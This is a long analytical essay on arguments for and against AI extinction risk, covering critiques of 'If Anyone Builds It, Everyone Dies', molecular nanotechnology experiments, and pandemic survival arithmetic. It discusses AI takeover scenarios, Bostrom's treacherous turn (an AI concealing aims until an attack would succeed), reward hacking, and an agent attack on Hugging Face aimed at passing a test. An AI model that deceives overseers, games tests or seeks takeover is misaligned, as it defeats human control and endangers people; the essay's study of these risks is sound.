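A review in the newsletter Changing Lanes, *Book Review*, disputes an earlier step in the argument. An AI can have misaligned goals only if it has goals at all, and the reviewer thinks Yudkowsky and Soares's book fails to show that it would. The book gives the example of a self-driving taxi that has memorised the route from Toronto's city hall to the airport. That taxi would be useless in Los Angeles, so a good one has to learn to plan routes anywhere. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that anything with such general skills will also have something like wanting. The reviewer replies that the taxi finds a way round a closed road because its design produces that output from that input, just as a chess program's design leads it to protect its queen.

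This objection is less damaging than it looks, because Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim that machines have feelings. As Kraus explains, they say a chess engine "wants" to win only in the sense that it defends its pieces, sets traps and takes its chances. A system that pursued an outcome in that way could be dangerous, whatever was going on inside it.

But a chess engine's "wanting" ends with the game, and it never tries to stop anyone from switching off the computer. The argument requires an AI that keeps the same goal from one task to the next and protects it from people who would change it. Piper likewise says the book barely defends this premise. She thinks most of the intelligent disagreement comes from people who expect a much better version of ChatGPT, which could help cure cancer without long-term aims of its own. She also notes that companies are working hard to build agents that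 act independently, so the safer kind may not be the only kind anyone makes.

The Changing Lanes reviewer partly changed his mind in 2026, when the newsletter reposted his review and he added a note about an experiment by the AI company Anthropic. Researchers asked models to grade transcripts and told them that a negative grade would lead to punishment for the transcript's author. The models gave positive grades about 74% of the time. When the researchers said instead that a positive grade would lead to punishment, the models, which had no memory of the first exercise, gave the same transcripts positive grades 3% of the time. The reviewer concluded that the models were choosing grades based on expected consequences, which he called a step towards a goal, though not yet a goal.

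The experiment weakens the claim that such models turn inputs into outputs without regard to the consequences. But reluctance to have someone punished is a familiar human attitude, so the result also fits Barnett and colleagues' view that AI drives are human-like. One reader thought the 2026 attack on Hugging Face by AI agents was a clearer case of AI systems wanting something, namely to pass a test. That attack needn't change Barnett and colleagues' view of AI motives, because they had already named reward hacking, where a system cheats to get a good score, among the most plausible risks. But it does show that an ordinary motive can lead to serious harm.

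### One attempt or many

Engineers made cars and aeroplanes safer by building them, seeing what went wrong and fixing it. Yudkowsky and Soares think this cannot work for superintelligence, because ideas tested on systems too weak to kill everyone must then succeed on the "first critical try" with a system strong enough to do so.

Barnett and colleagues question why there should be a sharp line between AI systems that people can easily shut down and systems that could take over the world. They use Microsoft as an example of something in between, because nobody could easily shut the company down but it couldn't take over the world. They expect AI to pass through a similar stage, in which the systems can sometimes resist control but people can still correct them. They point out that OpenAI's models became far more obedient from GPT-1 to GPT-5 because the company released them, saw problems and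 patched them.

In the book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI to young dragons that people try to enslave. They argue that the dragons will roast their masters once they are big enough, however slowly they grow. Barnett and colleagues answer that nobody knows whether slow growth makes a dragon easier to tame, because dragons don't exist.

Clara Collier worries about superintelligence, but she thinks the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* needs a sudden jump in ability. In *More Was Possible*, her 2025 review for *Asterisk*, she says the book spends two sentences on this idea in the introduction and never defends it. Yudkowsky once predicted that AI would spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but it has spent years there. He told her that his arguments don't depend on a rapid takeoff. In the discussion under *Contra Collier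 on IABIED*, Collier later conceded that she had described the required jump in too extreme terms. She still maintains that the book's scenario makes sense only if the first dangerous system is radically different from its predecessors.

*Contra Collier on IABIED* answers that a failed takeover by a weaker AI might teach people something, but would not give them experience with an AI strong enough to succeed. This is true even if progress is perfectly smooth. Suppose abilities grow slightly every day until a system can defeat humanity. That system is almost identical to the previous day's, so nearly everything people have learned about its abilities still applies, but its incentive has changed because an attack would now work. If the system knows this, Bostrom's treacherous turn can happen without any jump in intelligence.

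That reply assumes the system knows when it has become strong enough. Collier doubts that there is a fixed level of intelligence at which an AI can take over the world, since success also depends on how people and other AI systems respond. If Collier is right, a misaligned AI would have trouble telling when it could succeed, and some systems would probably act too soon. If ten successive misaligned models each had an independent 10% chance of making an attempt that failed in public, the chance of at least one such failure would be about 65%. People could then study a real failure, though they would still have to act on what they learned.

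Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research and once worked with Yudkowsky and Soares, has a lot of sympathy with the claim that everyone would die if somebody built a superintelligence with current techniques in a world like today's. But in *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, he says that the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, follows only with a further assumption, either that superintelligence arrives while the world is still much as it is now or that the changes that happen first make no difference. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares rely on the second assumption and say almost nothing to defend it. By the time anyone builds a superintelligence, researchers may have spent years working with powerful AI and watching it misbehave.

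Kraus points out that the AI in the Sable story can solve the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most important open problem in mathematics, yet its developer does no real safety testing and the world has no meaningful AI regulation. When a terrible plague follows, nobody suspects an AI, which Kraus finds unrealistic even now. Yudkowsky and Soares say in their supplement that humanity isn't great at responding to shocks, but Kraus considers that claim too sweeping to assess without a book of its own.

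Shlegeris puts much of his hope in earlier AI systems helping researchers align later ones. Yudkowsky and Soares object that an AI able to solve the problem would already be too dangerous to trust, and that people couldn't tell its good proposals from its bad ones. One commenter on Shlegeris's review compares the plan to going from alchemy to a Moon landing in about three years and succeeding on the first attempt. Another says he has never heard a remotely realistic story that ends well without an agreement to delay superintelligence for quite a while. These comments don't show that the plan would fail, but they make it hard to argue that continuous progress is enough to keep people safe.

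### Serious danger without near-certainty

The Changing Lanes review breaks the book's case into premises that all have to be true. A superintelligence must develop preferences, those preferences must conflict with ours, it must try to eliminate people, it must succeed, and people must be unable to learn by trial and error how to prevent this.

To be 95% sure that all five premises are true, you would need to be about 99% sure of each one, assuming the earlier ones are true. Few arguments about an unprecedented technology deserve that much confidence. But someone who gives each premise only a 60% chance, on the same assumption, still gets a risk of nearly 8%. Doubting every premise can therefore be enough to reject the book's near-certainty, but still leave a higher risk than anyone would accept of a plane crashing.

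Several critics hold this kind of view. Collier says she would have agreed with a book called *If Anyone Builds It, There's an Unacceptably High Chance We Might All Die*. Shlegeris would support the claim that it is unclear whether people will survive, and that developers aren't on course to show that powerful AI is safe. The philosopher Will MacAskill, who also criticised the book, wrote in the discussion under *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that he considers the risk of takeover high but not extremely high, "e.g. 1%-40%", and the current situation crazy.

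MacAskill disagrees with the book mainly about what people should do. He wants to try everything that helps a little, from technical research to ways of slowing AI down. He fears that if readers come to believe only a worldwide ban could save them, they may give up on other measures. He recalls trying to interest a wealthy donor in AI safety, but the donor dismissed it because he thought it meant stopping AI development.

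Defenders of the book reply that MacAskill has misread it, since it calls current safety work insufficient, not irrelevant. He answers that this still doesn't explain how anyone can be confident that all such work together, even with help from advanced AI, would make no real difference. One commenter asks in return why anyone should be confident that it would be enough. The evidence doesn't justify either kind of confidence, and someone who has neither can reasonably support safety research while also wanting governments to be able to stop AI development.

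### What an informative model would need

If arguments can't settle a question, scientists normally turn to experiments or mathematical models. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) examine why neither is easy here. They take no position on whether AI will cause extinction.

The Extinction-level Goodhart's Law is the hypothesis that virtually any goal we could specify for an AI would lead to human extinction if the AI pursued it to the extreme. It is named after Goodhart's Law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Even if the hypothesis is true, it implies actual extinction only if an AI can optimise that strongly, which may never be possible.

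They explain their method with a story about a rocket. Alice is sure that her rocket will reach the Moon. Bob says it will miss because it is pointing at where the Moon is now, and the Moon will have moved by the time the rocket arrives. Even a crude model can help settle this argument, but only if it includes the Moon's motion. Otherwise, the rocket's success in the model is no evidence against Bob's objection.

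In the same way, a model of extinction risk has to include the features on which the argument for that risk depends. Kovarik and colleagues list the necessary features and give examples that lack them:

| What the model needs | Why it matters | An example that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Human concepts such as "harm" are not basic parts of the model | The argument says that these concepts are hard to specify | A game with one action labelled "help" and another labelled "harm" |
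| Almost everything can be altered or taken apart | An AI may want the material | An online meeting space full of objects that do nothing |
| Some outcome represents human extinction | Otherwise it can't happen in the model | A boat-racing game in which the worst result is a crash |
| The AI has a way round its restrictions, such as copying itself or using other agents | The argument says that restrictions would fail | A model of Earth built inside *Minecraft* |
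| Its designers tried to represent reality | Otherwise its results may have no bearing on the world | Chess as a model of a medieval war |
| Experts can find nearly optimal strategies and prove that they are | Otherwise there is no rigorous result | The real world, or a perfect simulation of it |

The last requirement conflicts with the others because each feature that makes a model more relevant also makes it harder to analyse. Experts can solve some simple versions of poker, but players in those versions can't dismantle the poker table for raw materials. The real world meets all the other requirements but is far too complicated to solve. A model that experts can't solve might still be useful for experiments, but experiments that tell us much about powerful AI may require building it, which increases the risk if the risk is real. Kovarik and colleagues therefore suggest that current scientific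 methods might be unable to detect a risk of extinction from AI, even if one exists.

Barnett and colleagues are right that an untested theory can't justify near-certainty. But if we would lack a decisive test whether superintelligence is deadly or harmless, then the charge of unfalsifiability shouldn't change our estimate of the danger. The claim that developers can keep correcting AI all the way to superintelligence faces the same objection, because its last step is also untested.

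People still have to decide what to do. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor would prioritise reducing the uncertainty and making society more resilient, and they warn that drastic measures would make things worse if AI turns out to be normal. Piper illustrates Yudkowsky's answer with an aeroplane that has a 50% chance of crashing, which you would ground first and test afterwards. Her example is persuasive at 50%, but grounding aeroplanes over a one-in-a-million chance would keep them all on the ground, so choosing between these policies still requires some estimate of the risk.

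Kovarik and colleagues see some hope in dividing the problem into independent parts that simpler models could handle. Researchers might use one model to study when an AI benefits from dismantling its surroundings, and another to study how it could get around a restriction by acting through other agents. These models would not show how likely extinction is, but each could reveal that a step in the argument is weaker or stronger than it seems.

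## Can intelligence replace experiments?

The fastest extinction scenarios depend on technology that nobody has built. In Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter, an AI gets from its first designs to working molecular machines in about a week, which leaves time for only a few physical tests. Human engineers attempting something so new would expect to run thousands of tests and to learn a lot from the failures. The scenario therefore assumes that a superintelligence could work out by reasoning most of what people learn by trial and error.

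Some arithmetic shows how much depends on this. Suppose a project needs *n* rounds of work, each of which builds on the result of the one before. If every round takes *a* weeks of thinking and *b* weeks of testing, the whole project takes

T = *n* × (*a* + *b*)

A project that needs 100 rounds, each with two weeks of thinking and one week of testing, would take 300 weeks, or almost six years. An AI that thought instantly would still need 100 weeks, a third of the time. To finish in one week, it would have to succeed in a single round or find tests that take less than two hours. It could run many tests in parallel, but that would help only if it learned enough from each batch to skip later rounds.

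### The case for very few trials

Yudkowsky's main precedent is AlphaFold 2. He recalls that in 2008 he thought predicting protein shapes was the hardest step on an AI's way to nanotechnology. If he was right, a system with no general intelligence has already managed that step.

But AlphaFold 2 learned from about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had determined experimentally over roughly half a century. An AI designing a kind of machine that has never existed would have no such archive and would have to rely on general knowledge of chemistry. A superintelligence would surely get more out of the existing literature than we do, but nobody knows how much more.

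Yudkowsky and Soares also point to living things. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of their book's online supplement, describes the ribosome, the molecular machine that assembles proteins inside cells. Porcupines, fruit flies and bacteria all have essentially the same one. Ribosomes can also produce things that aren't made of protein, such as bone, by making proteins that put the other materials in place. So molecular machines can build complicated objects, including copies of themselves.

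Evolution found the ribosome through an enormous number of physical trials, so its existence isn't evidence that anyone could design something similar with very few. The ribosome also shows only that machines *like* living cells are possible, whereas the machines in Yudkowsky's strike have to do things no bacterium can. *Grey goo is unlikely*, an essay on self-copying machines that would outdo all biological life, lists physical obstacles to several of the proposed improvements on living cells. For example, a microscopic machine couldn't melt material to shape it, as many 3D printers do, because large differences in temperature don't last at that scale. Self-copying machines made largely of a rare element would soon run out of it, as a lack of iron often limits the growth of algae. A designer could avoid both problems by using common elements and no heat, but each choice rules out some designs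 that might have worked.

### Amodei's limits on intelligence

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects AI to speed up science enormously but doubts that it could transform the world in days. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he imagines millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He considers what they could achieve using an idea from economics, the "marginal return", which here means the gain from a bit more intelligence. A project that lacks something else may gain little from more intelligence, just as an air force with too few planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Amodei lists five factors that can limit the marginal return.

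| Limit | Amodei's example | Whether a misaligned AI could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| The speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at their own pace | Partly, with faster tests or more of them at once |
| Missing data | Particle physicists have many theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them | Only by collecting the data, which takes equipment |
| Complexity | Nobody can predict three orbiting bodies far ahead | Sometimes, by choosing designs in which the unpredictable details don't matter |
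| Constraints from humans | Legal requirements on clinical trials | It could break the law, but not openly while people can still stop it |
| Physical law | Nothing travels faster than light | No |

The last column goes beyond Amodei, who is writing about AI that respects human constraints. Engineers deal with complexity in the way this column describes. For example, they can build a pipe that works without predicting every swirl of water in it. But they usually discover such designs by building things, so getting around the third limit this way tends to mean running into the first.

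Amodei thinks an AI could loosen these limits over time, for example by inventing a laboratory method that replaces slow animal experiments or helping to build a bigger accelerator. He also thinks biology has been short of ideas as well as data. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of the field's progress, and that more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. His best example is the gene-editing technique CRISPR. Biologists had known about the bacterial defence system behind it since the 1980s, but they took about 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes, which is longer than any natural limit required.

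This supports Yudkowsky's view that a smarter mind could find a great deal in what we already know. But Amodei describes a virtual biologist that still runs experiments, by controlling laboratory robots or telling people what to test, and he says its speed comes from improving the whole research process. His forecast therefore doesn't support the idea that an AI could do without experiments.

A critic in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, asks how anyone can be confident that there is no way to speed up or avoid most of these bottlenecks. Nobody can be confident of that, and Amodei doesn't claim to be. But an AI that had only a week would have to avoid nearly all of them at once, and some ways of avoiding them, such as building new research equipment, would take longer than a week.

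In biology, theory still often can't predict what will happen in the laboratory. Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* gives the example of moving a single gene from a plant into a bacterium. Biologists often can't tell whether the bacterium will make a working protein until they try it. More than a hundred scientists are trying to build a "virtual cell", a computer model accurate enough to replace many such tests, but they first need to learn much more about cells through experiments.

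### Drexler's proposal

Molecular nanotechnology is a good test case because people have spent decades designing it on paper and have also tried to build it. *Nanosystems*, a 1992 book by the engineer Eric Drexler, made the first detailed case that it was feasible. Drexler wanted to build factories at the scale of molecules, with tiny arms and gears that put each piece exactly where it belongs.

Ordinary chemistry relies on molecules bumping into each other at random. In Drexler's method, called mechanosynthesis, a tool would hold a reactive fragment, press it against a chosen spot until a bond forms, and pull away. The proposed building material was "diamondoid", meaning diamond or something similarly stiff, because a floppy machine couldn't place atoms accurately.

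The Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?* describes the machine that a small group of researchers hoped to build this way. It would fit on a desk and make many products, including its own parts. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle began the group informally in 2000. The group listed four abilities it would need: forming bonds by mechanical force, assembling the parts under computer control, running millions of assembly lines in parallel, and designing and simulating it all beforehand. One of the medical robots the group hoped to make would have tens of thousands of components and many billions of atoms.

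The US National Research Council reviewed the idea in 2006. It noted that people had calculated how efficient such systems might be in theory. But it knew of no verifiable experimental results that would support a reliable prediction of whether they could work, and it recommended doing experiments.

### Ten months on diamond

In *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023), a computational physicist who writes as titotal investigated what became of the project. Most of the work was theoretical, titotal explains, and the basic task was to place one pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. A bricklayer can put a brick down and let go, but atoms have no grip to release, so titotal compares the task to laying a brick that is glued to your hand. You glue the other side to the wall, rip your hand away, and hope that the brick stays behind.

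In one paper, the group simulated a tool for this. The calculations showed that the carbon pair would readily attach to the diamond, releasing about 3 electronvolts of energy (the bonds involved have strengths of a few electronvolts each). Pulling the tool away and leaving the pair behind would take about 5 electronvolts. A machine could easily supply that, but tearing the pair off the diamond would take slightly less, and in four out of five simulated attempts the pair came away with the tool. A second version of the tool failed every time. The calculations also showed that two tools could fuse if they touched, which is a serious problem for a factory that needs huge numbers of them.

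A later paper called this analysis too simple and reported that the first tool worked every time in a more advanced simulation. titotal found that surprising but didn't feel qualified to judge it. Two competently run simulations of the same tool had produced nearly opposite results, and only a physical test could show which was right.

Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, led the only experimental team. He had published a sceptical critique of the idea in 2004, and the debate that followed led him to join the project. His team began work on diamond in 2008, but after ten months had only a few blurred images of the surface. Without clear images, they couldn't have told whether an atom had landed in the right place. The main problem was the microscope's tip, which is harder to repair when working on diamond. On silicon, a researcher can repair a damaged tip by pressing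 it gently into the surface. Diamond is too hard for that, so the team had to move the tip to a piece of metal, restore it there and bring it back. They later turned to silicon, where they flipped a tiny mechanical switch.

The tool's designers hadn't foreseen this obstacle, and titotal thinks a theorist could hardly have done so. A superintelligence that had read everything microscopists have written might well have foreseen it. But much of what experimenters know is never published, and they learn some of it only when the equipment fails.

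According to titotal, the collaboration faded in the early 2010s. It had planned to finish the first three of its four stages by 2023 and to sell nanofactories by 2030. Yudkowsky had been even more optimistic, guessing in 1999 that the technology would arrive by 2010.

### What one failed route shows

titotal guessed in 2023 that nanofactories were at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if they were possible at all. AI would speed this up, but titotal expected experiments to remain the bottleneck. The equations of quantum mechanics are too hard to solve exactly for anything this large, so researchers use approximations, and good ones can still take a supercomputer days or weeks. An AI trying to build the technology in secret would also face a dilemma. If it hired people to run a laboratory, it would have to work at their pace. If it wanted to work faster, it would first need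 an automated laboratory, which people would have to build, probably over several years.

Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, objected in the discussion under titotal's article. He thought the important question was whether a million superintelligences could develop some kind of nanofactory within a few years, and that the failure of Yudkowsky's first guess was very little evidence about that. People in the 19th century could have predicted heavier-than-air flight without being able to say how anyone would achieve it.

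His own estimates explain why he was so unmoved. He guessed there was a 50% chance of "some sort of super powerful nanofactory-like thing", but only about a 5% chance that it would be diamondoid. If diamondoid were proved impossible, rescaling the remaining probabilities would give 45/95, or about 47%, which is only about three points lower.

That calculation is too generous because it treats the other materials as unaffected by the failure. Some of the problems, such as tools that stick to each other and simulations that disagree, would probably arise with other materials as well. Another commenter pointed out that stiffness was supposed to make diamondoid machines precise. Softer materials would be easier to handle, but machines made from them would be harder to design because they would work more like living cells, where each step succeeds only some of the time and a repair system has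 to deal with the failures.

titotal and Kokotajlo agree more than their argument suggests. Both put the chance that some self-copying machine more impressive than a bacterium is physically possible at around 95%. They disagree about how long it would take to build one, and Kokotajlo admitted that his figure of 50% was a wild guess. He also imagined a whole nation of people obediently working for the AIs, and said that building the technology in secret would probably be much harder. His defence therefore fits the long, government-backed preparation in *AI 2027* much better than the strike in *AGI Ruin*, where the AI has one unwitting helper.

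Yudkowsky also replied, saying he had mostly switched to talking about "covalently bonded" bacteria because the word "diamondoid" makes people worry that nobody knows how to assemble a diamond lattice mechanically. The new phrase covers many more materials, which makes the claim more likely to be true but leaves critics with no particular design to test.

### Carbon on silicon in 2026

Research on diamondoid nanotechnology was more active than titotal believed. According to a biographical note in Somewhereville's *Frontiers of Longevity Science*, Freitas and Merkle, two of the field's best-known proponents, were working at a private firm called Nanofactory Corporation by 2008, and the Canadian Bank Note Company bought the firm in 2017. They have since co-written a series of preprints from CBN Nano Technologies in Ottawa, which the banknote company helps to fund.

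The Ottawa team solved the problem of the unreliable tip by reversing the microscope's usual setup. Normally, a sharp metal point scans a flat surface, and nobody knows exactly how the atoms at the end of the point are arranged. In the new method, a flat silicon chip moves over specially designed molecules that stand upright on a surface. Each molecule images the chip above it and can also add atoms to the chip or remove them.

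In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) used these molecules to place pairs of carbon atoms at chosen sites on the chip. They succeeded in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93%. They arranged nine pairs in the shape of an X, and made chains of four carbon atoms by adding a second pair on top of the first. Their most complicated pattern had eight atoms and took four steps, whose success rates ranged from 84% to 97%. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing the pattern without an error is about 70%.

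These experiments bear on an old dispute between Drexler and the chemist Richard Smalley. Smalley argued that mechanical tools would be too fat to control every atom involved in a reaction, and too sticky to let go of the ones they carried. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, from a newsletter written in the hope that nanotechnology will one day revive frozen patients, concludes that the results substantially support Drexler on this central point. Despite the newsletter's obvious sympathies, that seems right, because the tools do let go of the atoms they carry.

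They are still extremely far from a factory. At a 97% success rate per step, the chance of finishing 1,000 steps without a mistake is less than one in ten trillion. To have even odds of placing a billion atoms correctly, a machine that didn't check and repair its work could fail only about once in 1.4 billion steps. At one atom per second, the job would take more than 30 years, which is why the plan is to use millions of assembly lines. The Ottawa team works with one molecule at a time, in a vacuum at −269°C, and on silicon. Biostasis lists reloading the tools, running the process in parallel and having other laboratories replicate it among the tests still to come.

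The experiments also provide rare direct evidence on how far theory can replace trials. For the carbon to stay on the chip, its bond to the tool has to break before its bond to the silicon. Cowie and colleagues calculated the strengths of these bonds at 5.200 and 5.139 electronvolts respectively. The difference was too small to show reliably which would break first, but if anything it suggested that the carbon would stay on the tool. In the laboratory, the bond to the tool nearly always broke first. A fuller simulation of the whole movement gave the right result, but without the experiment nobody would have known which calculation to trust.

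Theory was more successful in a companion paper, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026). On bare silicon, the same tool left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. The results were so hard to control that the team could plan no more than about five steps in a row. They reasoned that a tool with a stronger central bond would keep its carbon and always remove silicon. They replaced the atom at that bond and shortened the tool's legs, and the new tool worked as intended in all 163 attempts.

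So a good idea can save many trials when the theory predicts a large difference. In the redesigned tool, the critical bond was about 0.3 electronvolts stronger than the carbon-silicon bond, whereas the two differed by only about 0.03 electronvolts in the original tool. A superintelligence could probably search for designs with large safety margins much better than people can, but there might be few designs for a machine with tens of thousands of parts in which every margin is large.

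These results make it more likely that molecular machines of Drexler's kind are possible, but they are much weaker evidence of how quickly an AI could build them. The first working carbon-placing tool came about 25 years after the first designs for one. Neglect may explain much of that delay. The Nanofactory Collaboration valued all the time and equipment its members contributed at only about $200,000 a year until 2007, and $800,000 a year from 2008 to 2010. Slow progress by a few poorly funded people is weak evidence about what a million superintelligences could do with a large budget.

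### AI in mathematics and in the laboratory

AI systems have advanced fastest where they can easily check their own work. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not yet released, under the title *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many include proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors. A mathematical AI can therefore try an idea, find that it fails and try another without a physical experiment.

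Laboratory science offers no such shortcut, and it is also harder there to tell who or what made a discovery. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times then asked, in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, how much credit belonged to people. A group in Copenhagen says it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. Claude may still have seen something the group had missed, just as Amodei thinks people missed something in CRISPR for decades. But if Claude started from four years of other people's research, the case is no evidence that an AI can do without such research.

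Automated laboratories have mostly sped up experiments rather than replaced them. The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, where robots mix and heat powders and software interprets the results, reported in 2023 that it had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. But it could produce samples faster than it could reliably check them. Outside chemists who reviewed the data concluded that none of the 41 was new, partly because the software had misidentified what the robots had made.

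In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported a more solid success. They connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory and asked it to find a cheaper way to make a protein outside living cells. It cut the cost by about 40% in six rounds of experiments, which tested more than 36,000 mixtures. Six rounds is impressively few, and shows how running tests in parallel can shorten a project. But 36,000 is a lot of physical trials to improve a process that already worked, and the AI could run them only because people had already built the laboratory.

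### Counting the trials

Better measurements could considerably narrow this disagreement. Announcements of AI discoveries usually describe what the system found but seldom include how many physical trials it saved. Researchers could choose a set of engineering problems in advance, randomly assign them to expert teams with and without AI, and count the trials and successive rounds of trials each team needs before an outside laboratory confirms its result. They would have to count failures too, because a team that reported only its lucky guesses could look efficient. Studies of how much AI helps novices with biology don't measure how many trials it saves experts, because the novices follow methods that experts already know.

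We would learn more from how the number of rounds changes between generations of AI than from any single result. If a problem takes 1,000 rounds today and each new generation halves the number, the tenth generation will need about one. If the number levels off at 100, a project with one-week tests will always take about two years, however capable the AI becomes. The most useful problems to test would be those least like anything in the training data. A covert strike with molecular machines depends on building new kinds of machines, and an AI that improves a familiar recipe in six rounds may need hundreds to build the first machine of its kind.

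## Could a disease reach every human population?

A pathogen copies itself, and the people it infects carry it from place to place. Nobody has to invent a new kind of machine, which may be why the Sable story and AI 2027 both use disease where Yudkowsky's earlier scenarios used nanotechnology. Vermeer's team judged that extinction would be extremely hard to cause in general, but couldn't rule out a pandemic causing it. A disease could kill billions of people without causing extinction, so the argument is about whether it could also kill the last few thousand.

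### Counting survivors

The number of survivors depends on how many people the disease reaches and how many of those people die:

survivors = population × (1 − share reached × share of those reached who die)

The world has about 8.2 billion people, which gives these results:

| Share of people reached | Share of those reached who die | Survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 820 million |
| 99% | 99% | 163 million |
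| 99.9% | 100% | 8.2 million |
| 100% | 99.99% | 820,000 |
| 99.99994% | 100% | Just under 5,000 |

The first row is roughly equal to the worst losses in the historical record, which affected only part of the world. In *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that epidemics after the arrival of European colonists killed 90% of the indigenous people of the Americas. The 1918 pandemic killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population. The fourth row is Vermeer's example in Scientific American, which he says would leave more than 800,000 survivors.

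Survivors are either people the disease misses or people who catch it and live, and extinction requires both groups to disappear. If a disease misses one person in a thousand, at least 8.2 million people survive, however deadly it is. Raising the death toll from 90% of the population to 99% means killing another 738 million people, most of them in cities and farming regions. The step from 99.99% to 99.99994% adds only about 815,000 deaths, but those people may be the hardest on Earth to reach.

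The formula counts all survivors equally, but where they live matters. If the 8.2 million were scattered at random, each would be one of a handful of people left in their town. If they all lived on a few islands that the disease never reached, they would still have their families, farms and governments.

### How few people are enough

Biologists call the smallest population with a good chance of surviving for a given time the minimum viable population. Estimates for humans range from about a hundred to many thousands, because they depend on the probability of survival and the length of time chosen.

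Part of the calculation is genetic. In a small group, people soon have to have children with relatives, and harmful inherited conditions become more common. Geneticists measure this with the effective population size, *N*ₑ, which is the size of an idealised population that would lose genetic diversity at the same rate. It is usually much smaller than the number of people, because some are too old or too young to have children and others never do. The share of diversity left after *t* generations is

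(1 − 1/(2*N*ₑ))ᵗ

Conservationists have long used an effective population size of 50 as the minimum for avoiding inbreeding and 500 as the minimum for staying able to adapt. A population with an effective size of 50 loses 1% of its genetic diversity each generation and keeps about 90% after ten generations, or roughly 250 years, compared with 99% for an effective size of 500. An article in The Conversation applies these minimums to survivors of an imaginary apocalypse and converts them to 250 to 500 people and 2,500 to 5,000 people.

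Other estimates differ mostly because researchers were asking different questions. Clabby (2010), in *A Magic Number?*, reports that an Australian team proposed a figure of 5,000 adults for mammals, insects, plants and everything else. The team was looking for a population that would last, which is a higher standard than temporary survival. The anthropologist Cameron Smith, quoted in Live Science, thinks a few hundred people could probably survive for many centuries, as many small populations have.

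Smith gave a much higher minimum of 14,000 for a spaceship crew that would have to live in isolation for generations, while a rival researcher, Marin, got 98 from a computer model (Euronews, 2018). Smith objected that a genetic minimum leaves out real-world concerns, and he started from the demographics of actual populations.

Five thousand is therefore a cautious threshold. A smaller population would not be extinct and could recover. A group of 300 could die out in one bad winter, but if it survived and doubled every 50 years, it would reach almost 5,000 in two centuries.

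These minimums apply to people who can meet. Five thousand survivors in a hundred separate groups of 50 would be in more danger than 1,000 in one valley with good soil. The worldwide total can therefore be misleading. Survival depends mostly on whether at least one group is large enough, can feed itself and stays out of reach.

Suppose there are 100 such groups, each with an independent 5% chance of escaping. The chance that none of them escapes is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. But if all the groups relied on the same protection, and it had a 5% chance of working everywhere and otherwise failed everywhere, the chance that none escaped would be 95%. The chance that a disease reaches every group therefore depends heavily on how different their circumstances are.

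### Islands and remote communities

*No Place to Hide?*, a review of how well different regions might withstand a global catastrophe, identifies large islands as good refuges because they can close their borders and the ocean moderates changes in their climate. The best candidates are remote islands that grow their own food, such as New Zealand, or Australia if it counts as an island. New Zealand alone has more than five million people, a thousand times the cautious minimum for survival. A disease that killed everyone outside New Zealand would kill over 99.9% of humanity without threatening the survival of the species.

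Small islands such as Tuvalu are less promising as refuges, because they are exposed to storms and rising seas and often can't support themselves. Larger islands may also run short of fuel and medicine if they have no factories to make them. Cities are especially vulnerable because they need constant deliveries of food. These shortages could kill many people on an island that had kept the disease out, though people lived on most of these islands for centuries without imported fuel or modern medicine.

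Past pandemics show that isolation can keep a disease out of a population. In 1918 the governor of American Samoa closed its harbours and nobody there died of influenza, while neighbouring Western Samoa let in a ship from New Zealand and lost about a fifth of its people. Tuvalu kept Covid-19 from spreading among its residents until late 2022. Remoteness alone wasn't enough, since the virus reached a research base in Antarctica in the first year of the pandemic.

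Tuvalu could wait so long partly because ships kept bringing supplies. After a worldwide collapse, the supplies would stop, but so would most of the travellers who might bring the disease. The danger is greatest before then, while ships and planes are still running and people don't yet know to stop them. Isolation helps only communities that hear about the disease in time or have so little contact with outsiders that they don't need the warning.

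### Why disease seldom ends a species

Infectious disease contributed to 3.7% of known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008, according to research that ÓhÉigeartaigh cites. Many of those species were already losing their habitat or had few members left, so disease was not necessarily the main cause. He thinks a natural pandemic is very unlikely to be the main cause of human extinction, and knows of no credible work that describes a plausible way for it to happen.

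One reason a disease might not reach everyone is that an epidemic ends when too few people are left to infect. If each infected person would pass a disease to three others when nobody is immune, and everyone mixes at random, a standard model predicts that about 6% of people, or nearly 500 million worldwide, never catch it. Real populations don't mix at random, so some remote groups would escape even a disease that spread much more easily.

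But the 3.7% figure is a poor guide to diseases that can infect several species. A disease that has almost wiped out one species can survive in another and keep infecting the last members of the first. Ecologists have linked a fungal disease of this kind to the loss of about 90 amphibian species. Most of that research came out after the 3.7% estimate, and the estimate covers only extinctions that somebody noticed and explained.

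### Mirror life

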